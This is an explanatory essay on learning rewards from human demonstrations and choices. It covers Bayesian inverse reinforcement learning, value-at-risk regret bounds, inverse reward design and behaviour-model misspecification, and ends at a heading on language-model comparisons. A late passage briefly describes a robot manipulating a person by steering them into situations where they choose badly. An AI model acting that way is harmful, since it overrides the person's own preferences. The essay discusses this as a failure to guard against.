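Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. In a 10 × 10 grid, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the target environment, each directional action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The centroid's policy was similar to one that matched the demonstrator's state-action occupancies as closely as possible. Under both policies, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same states.

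Lazzati and Metelli use their prior to give every policy equal weight when there is no other information, and they don't claim that people's rewards follow it. But the weights are equal only in the source environment, and the same prior may favour some policies in the target. A different prior could favour a different policy, and an average regret of 1/12 doesn't rule out a regret of 1. If we have a prior we trust, we can also limit the regret on a set of rewards that has most of the probability, which is a compromise between the average and the worst case.

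## Covering most of the probability instead of every reward

Worst-case methods guard against every reward that fits the demonstrations, however unlikely it is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns each reward a probability. We can then look for a policy that has low regret with, say, 95% probability, and accept that it may do badly under the remaining rewards.

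### From a prior to a posterior

The method combines a prior over rewards with a likelihood, the probability that the demonstrator would act as they did if a particular reward were correct. Most papers use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(κ × Q(s, a)), where Q again assumes optimal behaviour after the action. The rationality level κ is the inverse of β in the earlier table. A demonstrator with κ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large κ almost always chooses optimally. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the demonstrated choices. The posterior is the likelihood multiplied by the prior, rescaled so that the total is 1.

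Suppose κ = 5 and a person chooses drink A over drink B. The probability of this choice is 0.99 if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, 0.62 if A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4, and 0.38 if A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.5. This one choice makes the last reward less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so most methods sample from it with a random walk called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the reward and is more likely to accept it if the new reward has a higher posterior probability. This is slow because every proposal requires solving a new planning problem to find Q. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) samples Q instead, then computes the reward in a single calculation as Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected value of the largest Q in the next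 state.

### Credible sets and confidence sets

A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. This sounds like a 95% confidence set, but the two give different guarantees.

Suppose every triple of rewards for A, B and C between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and the person chooses optimally. After they take A over B, all the triples with a ≥ b are equally likely. The probability that serving A has regret above x is then (1 − x)³/3, so its regret is at most 0.47 with 95% probability. The rewards that satisfy this bound form a 95% credible set.

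A person whose rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0 always takes A over B, and serving them C has a regret of 0.9, so the credible set never contains their reward. A 95% confidence set would have to contain any person's reward, including this one's, at least 95% of the time.

The credible set's guarantee applies across a population. If many people's rewards follow the prior and each person chooses A over B, 95% of them lose at most 0.47 in reward when served C. That may be enough for a company that sells thousands of robots, if its prior is accurate, but it doesn't protect a customer who detests C.

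### A high quantile of the regret

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a bound for any given policy:

- Draw N rewards from the posterior.
- Compute the policy's regret under each one.
- Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
- Report the regret at a position slightly above the chosen quantile.

The α-quantile of the regret is called the value at risk. With α = 0.95, it is the regret that the policy exceeds under only 5% of the posterior. Reading it directly from the sorted list would give an estimate that is too low about half the time, because the list is only a sample. Brown and Niekum therefore move up to position

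k = Nα + z × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where z = 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the reported regret is at least the true quantile. The formula comes from the binomial distribution, since each sampled regret has a probability α of falling below the quantile.

Their random walk took 10,000 steps. Dropping the first 100 and keeping every 20th of the rest leaves 495 samples. With α = 0.95, the plain estimate is the 471st regret, and the formula gives k = 478. For a robot that serves C in the drinks example, the 478th regret is typically about 0.52, and the exact quantile is 0.47. With α = 0.99, we need about 300 independent samples to get any bound, because a smaller sample too often has no regret above the quantile.

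The margin applies to a policy chosen without using the samples. Brown and Niekum also improve a policy by repeatedly changing its action in the state where the change most reduces the value at risk. The resulting policy can fit chance features of the samples, so its bound needs a fresh set.

#### Grid and driving experiments

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with one based on feature counts, which is the largest difference between the policy's and the demonstrator's counts for any one feature. If the demonstrator is optimal and the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, the policy's regret can't exceed this difference. But the feature-count bound doesn't account for which weights make the demonstrated actions likely.

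On 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, the feature-count bound was never too low, but the value-at-risk bounds were much tighter and rarely too low. For policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the 0.95 value-at-risk bound was at least the true regret in 98% of cases. It was too high by 0.94 on average after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. A guarantee derived from Syed and Schapire's work was too high by 143 and 48 after the same numbers of demonstrations. No policy in these grids can have a regret above 10, so that guarantee was useless with so few demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculated that the guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to match their bound after one.

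In the driving test, a single demonstration showed a car changing lanes at random while avoiding collisions. The table gives the bounds for three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95 value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

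The feature-count bound ranks the safest policy last because that policy spends more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The posterior puts little weight on rewards that make lane choice so important, since the demonstrator kept changing lanes but always avoided collisions.

### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) divides a policy's regret by that of a random policy. The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a policy that does only as well as the random one. The robot stops once the 0.95 value-at-risk bound on this normalised regret falls below a threshold, such as 0.3.

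They compared this rule with stopping when the learned policy stays the same for several demonstrations, and with stopping when the policy correctly predicts held-out demonstrations. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops as soon as its policy is good enough. In a grid and a driving task, the value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. Waiting for a stable policy took slightly fewer demonstrations, but its F1 score was much lower. A policy may stop changing just because the last few demonstrations contained the same information.

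Eleven people then taught the robot themselves, with a threshold of 0.3. The table shows the share of states they had to demonstrate and their rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the final policy matched what they wanted.

| Stopping rule | Grid: states shown | Grid: rating | Driving: states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Stable policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
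| Held-out test | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task.

Dividing by the random policy's regret removes the arbitrary scale of the reward, but it also makes trivial losses look large. If a robot serves C and the person likes B better by only 0.001, the robot's regret is 0.001 and the regret of choosing at random is 0.0005, so the normalised regret is 2. After the person takes A over B, the probability that B is better than C is still one third, so the robot would keep asking. Further choices between A and B might never let the robot stop, because they give no information about C.

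#### A guarantee that the questions will end

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how many demonstrations a robot needs before some policy has regret below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The robot asks for a demonstration from the state where it expects to learn most about whether its current actions are optimal, nearly optimal or clearly wrong. Earlier guarantees for choosing demonstrations assumed a perfect expert, but this bound allows a Boltzmann demonstrator with a known rationality level.

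The bound is far too large to be practical. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, κ = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 58 billion demonstrations. In experiments on 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to states the policy visits often reached ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries, each about a single state.

In those grids it did better than an older rule, which Trinh and colleagues also use. The older rule requests a demonstration at the state with the highest value at risk, but the regret from that state may come from a decision much later on the path, where a demonstration would be more useful. When the robot could start anywhere in an 8 × 8 grid, the older rule did about as well.

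### Balancing the average and the tail

The value at risk does not depend on how large the regrets beyond the quantile are. Suppose C is probably the best drink, but there is a 4% probability that the person is allergic to it, in which case serving it has a regret of 1. The 0.95 value at risk of serving C is then 0. The conditional value at risk is the average regret over the worst 5% of cases, which is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

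Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

λ × average performance + (1 − λ) × average performance in the worst cases

With λ = 1 the policy depends only on the average, and with λ = 0 only on the worst cases. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, but optimizing this combination over a list of sampled rewards is a linear program. Performance can mean the policy's value, its lead over the demonstrator, or its negative regret, as in this table for the drinks after the person optimally takes A over B.

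| Policy | Average regret | 0.95 value at risk | Average of the worst 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve B | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Always serve C | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Serve each half the time | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

Always serving C beats the equal mixture if λ is above about 0.68. Below that, the mixture's smaller regret in the tail outweighs its higher average regret. The minimax-regret policy is therefore reasonable here even for someone who accepts the prior, if they care enough about bad outcomes.

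Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that becomes more likely to cause expensive damage as it ages. The policy planned for the average cost never replaced the machine's parts. The policy planned for the worst 1% of cases always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate values of λ much improved the worst cases for a small loss on average.

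In another test, a robot saw one demonstration that avoided red squares, but started in a part of the grid the demonstration didn't cover. When it planned only for the worst cases and measured its performance relative to the demonstrator, it avoided red completely. When it measured performance by the value itself, it took a shortcut through one red square, because white squares might also be penalized and the longer route crossed more of them. The choice of performance measure can therefore change which behavior counts as cautious, even with the same posterior. Brown and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

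### Terrain the designer never considered

Demonstrations are not the only possible evidence about a reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a reward that someone has written down as evidence about what they want, instead of as a final definition. A designer usually has particular situations in mind, so the written reward is informative only about those. The likelihood is

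probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(κ × the true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think about it. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. When the robot later encounters lava, it plans for the worst reward among its posterior samples and goes around. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through it.

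The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. Lava produced unusual measurements, and some of the sampled rewards gave those measurements a low value. The robot entered lava more often when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

This caution applies to everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

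The plan also depends on a reference point because planning for the worst reward, like maximin, is sensitive to constants that behaviour can't reveal. If we shift the features so that one of two actions always has a value of 0, the robot takes that action unless the other is better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features in training, which makes the robot favour familiar terrain. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

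### Where the probabilities can go wrong

#### A prior that data cannot correct

In the drinks example, the person's choice between A and B leaves the probabilities for C as they were in the prior. If the prior had made C equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 0.5, the 0.95 value at risk of serving C would be 0.58. With a range from 0.5 to 1, it would be 0.08. However many choices between A and B we observed, we still wouldn't know which prior to use. Computing a reward centroid requires choosing a prior for the same reason.

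Economists have studied this problem in models of how shocks spread through an economy. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) explains that where the likelihood is flat, the posterior follows the prior, even with unlimited data. Giacomini and Kitagawa's remedy keeps a single prior for whatever the data can determine and considers every possible prior for the rest. According to *SVARs with breaks* (2024), the resulting regions cover the whole set of explanations that fit the data, and do so with the correct long-run frequency, as a confidence set would.

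The remedy shows how much of a conclusion comes from the prior. In a model of the oil market, *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) found that the prior had little influence on the estimated effects of a supply shock, but noted that in some other applications it contributed much of the apparent information. In the drinks example, the remedy would bring back the worst case, because one of the priors it considers puts all its weight on A and B being worth 1 and C being worth 0. Serving C could therefore still have a regret of 1.

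#### The wrong rationality level

Suppose a person takes A nine times and B once. The Boltzmann model fits this best when κ × (a − b) = log 9, or about 2.2. If the person's rationality level is 2.2, A is better by 1. But if we assume a level of 50 instead, we infer that A is better by only 0.04 and that serving B is almost harmless. More choices in the same proportion would make us more confident in the wrong answer.

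Brown and Niekum found this effect in grids where the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. With κ = 50, their bound was often below the true regret. With κ above 1 and up to 10, the bound was rarely too low and still tighter than the feature-count bound. They also removed repeated state-action pairs from the data because the likelihood was sensitive to them. Removing repeats would reduce nine choices of A and one of B to one of each, which suggests that the drinks are equally good.

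Trinh and colleagues found that their stopping rule tolerated some noise. The rate at which it wrongly classified the demonstrations as sufficient stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. They suggest estimating a person's rationality level before teaching begins.

#### Inaccurate posteriors and missing samples

Even with the right prior and rationality level, an algorithm may approximate the posterior badly. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to fit a Gaussian distribution over Q-values, which is much faster than a random walk. On 100 random grids, their 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an older fast method. In this test, the rewards were Gaussian like the prior and the demonstrator followed the assumed model, so the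 result shows that the approximation is accurate but not that the assumptions would suit a person.

The extreme cases were harder to approximate. The table shows the results when the robot planned for the worst 10% of cases instead of the average. Bajgar and colleagues scored each policy against a more exact posterior from the slower sampling method. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the best policy scores 100. Under the posterior, the same two policies average 5.4 and 64.0. A policy can average more than 100 because the posterior includes rewards under which higher scores are possible.

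| Posterior used for planning | Planning for | Average return | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling | Average | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow sampling | Worst 10% | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation | Average | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation | Worst 10% | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the fast approximation, planning for the worst cases lowered the average by about 17 points and barely changed the results in those cases. The method has also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels about as well as a leading method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. However, those games have no exact posterior to check its intervals against.

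In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, the robot had a limited number of sampled rewards, so choosing the worst one separately for each step of a route worked much better than choosing one for the whole route. Suppose each sample has an independent 10% chance of giving a particular type of terrain a very low reward. A few dozen samples will almost certainly include a low reward for each of three types, but only one sample in 1,000 gives all three a low reward.

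Rare rewards cause the same difficulty for the conditional value at risk. If a disastrous reward has a posterior probability of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that none of 495 independent samples includes it, and a 14% chance that none of 2,000 does. When no sample includes it, the estimated average of the worst cases leaves out the disaster.

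## The case for caution when the demonstrator is a person

Suppose a robot has a policy with regret of at most ε under every reward that explains a person's choices. The robot doesn't seem to need to identify which of these rewards is the person's own, because the policy does well under all of them. This is the main argument that caution makes learning from human choices safer, and it has four premises.

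| Premise | What it adds | What data can show about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person's true reward is in the set. | A bound for every reward in the set also covers the person's own. | Choices can sometimes refute it but can't confirm it. |
| 2. Some policy has regret of at most ε under every reward in the set, in the target environment. | The robot has something safe to do. | The robot can calculate this from the set and the environment model. |
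| 3. The environment model is accurate. | The regret the robot calculates is close to the regret that occurs. | Observed outcomes can test it, for actions someone has tried. |
| 4. Low regret under the true reward is good for the person. | A bound on a number becomes a statement about the person. | Choices alone can't test it. |

If all four premises hold, the policy serves the person whichever reward is true. The argument is valid, so any objection has to be to one of the premises.

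A larger set of rewards is more likely to contain the true reward, as premise 1 requires, but it is harder to find a policy that does well under every reward in it, as premise 2 requires. If the set contains every possible reward, premise 1 is certainly true and premise 2 fails for any useful ε.

Premise 3 is the easiest to repair. If the transition probabilities in the target environment are slightly wrong, the regret bound grows only by the small amount given earlier for a slightly changed environment. In the source environment, the person's beliefs are what matter. If someone goes to the study because they wrongly think the kitchen is locked, a robot that knows the kitchen is open will infer that they prefer the study. Premise 1 fails in this case, even though the robot's model is accurate.

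### Separating preferences from irrationality

Premise 1 depends on the behaviour model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't learn this model from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy exactly still has to split it into a planner and a reward, and more observations wouldn't help.

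Any reward can explain a person's behaviour, because for every reward there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. A person who always takes drink A over drink B might prefer A and choose the best drink, prefer B and choose the worst drink, or have no preference and take A out of habit. If the person is known to be optimal, watching them in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about their reward. This need not help when the planner is unknown, since each explanation can fit the person's behaviour in every environment.

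Worst-case planning fails unless we assume something about the person's planner. For any reward r with values between 0 and 1, a policy's regrets under r and under the reversed reward 1 − r add up to the difference between the best and worst policies' values under r. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half of that difference. For a robot choosing between A and B, this makes the worst-case regret at least 1/2, even if the person has taken A a thousand times. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues for the general bound.

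#### Why simplicity does not settle it

In many learning problems, we deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. They then construct three unhelpful explanations for any policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere
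- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others

A short program can build each of the three unhelpful explanations from the policy. Every other explanation also produces the policy when we apply its planner to its reward, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three unhelpful ones are therefore among the simplest explanations.

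Someone could rule out these three by hand, but the behaviour also stays the same if we reverse both a reasonable reward and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This reversal adds only a few symbols to the description. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of description, a difference of ten bits would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But the proof only limits the difference in length and doesn't show which explanation is shorter. Even if we knew the odds, a worst-case method that keeps both rewards couldn't use them.

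#### Replies to the argument

These results hold for any programming language that can express the constructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the simplest explanation. They point out that such an account would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

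One reply to the conjecture is that a reasonable account can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the person's behaviour. If people act on something like goals and imperfect plans, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain those goals and plans. The three unhelpful explanations would then contain the same program plus a few extra symbols. We also trust simplicity when we divide the history of the physical world into laws and starting conditions, even though similarly unhelpful divisions are possible there.

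The comparison with physics has a weakness. Dividing physics into laws and starting conditions lets us predict the results of experiments nobody has run, some of which we could run. But once we can predict what a person would do in every situation, no further experiment on their choices can show which were mistakes. The reply also doesn't address the reversed planner and reward.

We could instead ask the person what they meant to do. If they say "I meant to take B", we get evidence that we couldn't get from their choice alone. But speaking is also behaviour, so to interpret it we need to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want.

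Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions. They reason that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants. A tolerance is one such assumption. If a person chooses A over B, they lose 1 under a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B, so any tolerance below 1 excludes that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that the tolerance must come from something other than the person's choices.

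### Errors in the behaviour model

No simple model describes people exactly, so it matters which modelling errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that assumes one behaviour model while the person follows another. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour if the assumed model were correct. The table shows for which errors every such reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or the same ranking of all policies, in the source environment.

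| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong rationality level |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for randomness |

Suppose a person takes the best of three drinks 40% of the time, the worst 35% and the middle one 25%. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model would rank the worst drink above the middle one but still identify the best.

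The result for the optimal model is less damaging to a method that keeps the whole set. If A and B are equally good and the person always takes A, a learner that expects people to use every optimal action would wrongly conclude that A is better. The feasible set defined earlier contains every reward with a ≥ b, so it still includes the true reward. Uniform near-optimality requires the true reward to be in the set, but the other rewards don't have to resemble it.

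A wrong rationality level is worse for a regret bound than the table suggests. The ranking of policies stays correct, but assuming too high a level shrinks the inferred differences between rewards, as in the earlier example of a person who takes A nine times and B once. The certified regret is then too small by the same factor.

#### How small an error can matter

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if behaviour changes gradually with the reward, as in the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a reward at a distance of almost 1.

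A Boltzmann-rational person with a rationality level of 5 chooses A about 50.1% of the time if A is better by 0.001, and about 49.9% of the time if B is better by the same amount. A tiny change in frequency therefore reverses the inferred ranking, but acting on the wrong ranking loses only 0.001 in reward. The proof uses pairs of rewards that are nearly equal in every entry, so planning with one leads to little regret under the other if we measure regret on a fixed scale. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against learning someone's exact ranking than against bounding their regret.

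Skalse and Abate also proved that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. This holds for every model whose output is unchanged by potential shaping, unless actions have no effect on which state comes next. The proof moves large amounts of reward between earlier and later steps, so the result depends on whether rewards are bounded.

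If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a small tolerance is enough to handle a small error. Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.901 changes the value of any policy by at most about 0.004. A person who plans optimally with 0.901 therefore has a regret of at most 0.008 when the robot assumes 0.9. A tolerance of 0.008 keeps the true reward in the set, while a tolerance of zero may exclude it.

Larger errors can still cause serious mistakes. Suppose an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5 takes a cake worth 0.55 now over a dinner worth 1 on the next step, because the delay reduces the dinner's present value to 0.5. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the cake is worth at least 0.9 times as much as the dinner. If both are later available at the same time, the robot certifies that serving the cake has a regret of at most 0.1, but the true regret is 0.45.

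Errors about the effects of actions matter too. Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward can depend on where an action leads, as with the bus to the park or the market, any error in the assumed transition probabilities can leave the learned reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Restricting the set to rewards that depend only on the state and action avoids this ambiguity, but it may exclude the person's true reward if they care where an action leads.

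The robot can also be wrong about which actions the person could have taken. If the shop had run out of B, the person's choice of A is not evidence of how much they value B. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

#### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They showed that it is possible to construct small biases that make the error in the reward arbitrarily large, but also gave conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the error in the behaviour model. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the conditions require a single best-fitting reward, which most problems don't have, and that it is unclear how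 often another condition holds.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm from irrational behaviour with the harm from misunderstanding it. Its experiments simulated people with several kinds of bias in randomly generated environments and a driving task. When the robot knew the type of bias, some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. Assuming that everyone followed the Boltzmann model harmed inference much more than any of these differences between biases did.

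In one example, a person in a grid could plan only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward at the bottom and did not notice one at the top. The Boltzmann model could explain this path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. More examples of the same behaviour would make the robot more confident in that conclusion.

These results support work on better behaviour models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two approaches. One is to add known biases by hand, such as a preference for immediate rewards that fades over time. The other is to learn the model from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried the second approach, learning the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

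### A certificate that is wrong

A single mistake can make premise 1 fail. Suppose a person's true rewards are 1 for drink B, 0.6 for C and 0.5 for A. They take A over B by mistake, perhaps because they misread a label. Later they correctly take C over A.

As before, a robot that assumes the person chose optimally concludes that C is at least as good as B and certifies that serving C has zero regret, but the true regret is 0.4. The calculation is correct and the two choices are consistent with each other, so nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

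The person lost 0.5 on the first choice, so a larger tolerance would have kept the true reward. The table shows how the bound depends on what the robot assumes.

| Assumed limit on the person's losses | True reward in the set? | Largest regret of serving C over the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.1 on each choice | No | 0.2 |
| 0.5 in total | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on each choice | Yes | 1 |

If the robot assumes a total loss of at most 0.5, it gets a weaker but true guarantee that serving C has a regret of at most 0.5. Serving B could still have a regret of 1, so the minimax-regret policy serves B one time in three, which reduces the worst-case regret to 1/3. Its expected regret under the true reward is about 0.27. Limiting the loss on each choice to 0.5 also keeps the true reward in the consistent set, but then the choices put no bound on the regret of serving C.

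Others have found the same trade-off for different methods. In Villin and colleagues' bound, a mistaken expert adds a term proportional to the expert's regret, so the robot still has to know how large that regret might be.

Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small tolerance and adjusting it based on the learned policy's performance. This works if someone can judge the results before a bad policy does harm. In the drinks example, a tolerance of zero fits the choices perfectly, so the robot would have no reason to increase it until the person complained. Kim and colleagues propose starting with a large tolerance and reducing it, which is safer, although a very large tolerance allows so many rewards that no policy does well under all of them.

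#### When the choices contradict each other

Now suppose the person also correctly takes B over C. If all three choices were optimal, then a ≥ b, c ≥ a and b ≥ c, so all three drinks must be equally good. Only constant rewards remain in the set, so the robot would certify both B and C. The robot has become more confident, although the contradictory choices should have made it less so.

We can detect the contradiction by requiring a minimum difference between some of the rewards. If the rewards for B and C must differ by at least 0.3, no reward fits all three choices, and the robot should treat this as a failed check of the behaviour model.

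One remedy is to raise the tolerance until some reward fits. In this example, a tolerance of 0.15 on each choice is just enough, with B better than A by 0.15 and A better than C by 0.15. The robot would correctly serve B, but it would calculate the regret of serving C as 0.3 when the true regret is 0.4. The smallest tolerance that fits the data is only a lower limit on the person's mistakes. This limit can be zero for someone who makes the same mistake every time, because they may never contradict themselves.

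### When low regret is not enough

Even with the correct reward, a low regret may hide something the person cares about. An expected regret of 0.05 can mean a loss of 0.05 every time or a loss of 1 one time in twenty. The difference doesn't matter if the reward correctly describes how the person weighs these risks, but if it doesn't, premise 4 fails.

Premise 4 also requires the same reward to explain what the person chose and to measure what is good for them. What they choose and what is good for them can differ when they lack information. Someone who has never tasted B may choose A because it is familiar, even though they would prefer B after trying it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what people want while they are still learning. It notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes their policy stays the same over time. It also makes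 weaker assumptions than previous work on assisting a learner, which required the person to choose almost optimally or always take what currently looked best.

A simple way to allow for learning is to trust early choices less. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator a separate tolerance, so we could treat a person before and after they gain experience as two demonstrators. For example, we might allow a loss of 0.5 on choices made in the first week and 0.1 on later ones. This helps only if the person eventually learns which drink they like.

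Preferences can also change for other reasons. If a person chooses drink A over drink B in winter and B over A in summer, the only rewards that make both choices optimal value the drinks equally. The robot would then certify A in both seasons. Including the season in the state fixes this, but the robot then needs demonstrations from each season. If a preference changes permanently, we could discard the old choices, which leaves more rewards consistent with the remaining demonstrations. Someone still has to decide whether an earlier preference should count, for example when a person has asked the robot in advance not to serve them alcohol.

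A robot that acts on a person's preferences may also influence that person. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a robot manipulates someone, or overrides their preferences, when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly according to their own reward. A bound on regret doesn't rule this out if the robot has inferred the wrong reward from the choices it encouraged.

If two people share the robot, each has their own true reward. Suppose one prefers drink B by 0.4 and the other prefers drink C by 0.4. If the robot treats their choices as one person's, it concludes that B and C are equally good. It should instead keep a separate set of consistent rewards for each person and limit the regret under both sets. Serving each drink half the time gives each person a regret of 0.2. Comparing these regrets assumes that a loss of 0.2 matters equally to both people, which their choices can't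 establish.

One person's values can also conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a person's answer depends on how we ask, there may be no single true reward for the set to contain.

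### Asking when the worst case is bad

Caution may still be useful when it gives the robot no guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback, if available, when no policy has a small worst-case regret. A robot could ask the person whenever the worst-case regret exceeds some threshold. After seeing the person choose A over B, the robot has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5 whether it serves B or C, so it would have a good reason to ask.

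The bound on the robot's regret depends on which question it asks. If it offers A and C, it might be able to infer that C is better than B, but this relies on both the old choice and the new one. Asking directly about B and C relies only on the new choice. If the person may lose up to 0.1 with each choice, the robot's regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 with the direct question, but at most 0.2 with the indirect one. In the example with the misread label, the direct question would have led the robot to serve B, so the earlier mistake would have done no harm.

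Some questions can't reduce the worst-case regret far enough. With a tolerance of 0.1, the person could choose B over C a hundred times and C could still be better by 0.1. A robot that keeps asking until its worst-case regret is below 0.05 would never stop asking this question. Worst-case regret can also be high because of rewards that hardly anyone has, and then the robot interrupts the person for little benefit. Asking is a better default when a mistake would be serious and answering takes only a few seconds.

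The main weakness is that the signal depends on premise 1. A large worst-case regret shows that the rewards in the set call for different actions, but the robot can't use it to detect that the true reward is missing from the set. In the drinks example, the worst-case regret fell to zero after the second choice, so the robot would have stopped asking just as it started serving the wrong drink. If it had also offered both B and C at random one time in twenty, it would have discovered the problem after about 20 servings on average, as long as the person read the labels correctly.

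## Human comparisons and language models

A person's choice between B and C is a comparison. Developers of language models collect many such comparisons. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward.

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. There is only one step, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. The difficulty is that people compare only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and training can push the model towards answers unlike any they compared.

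### What one choice shows about the reward

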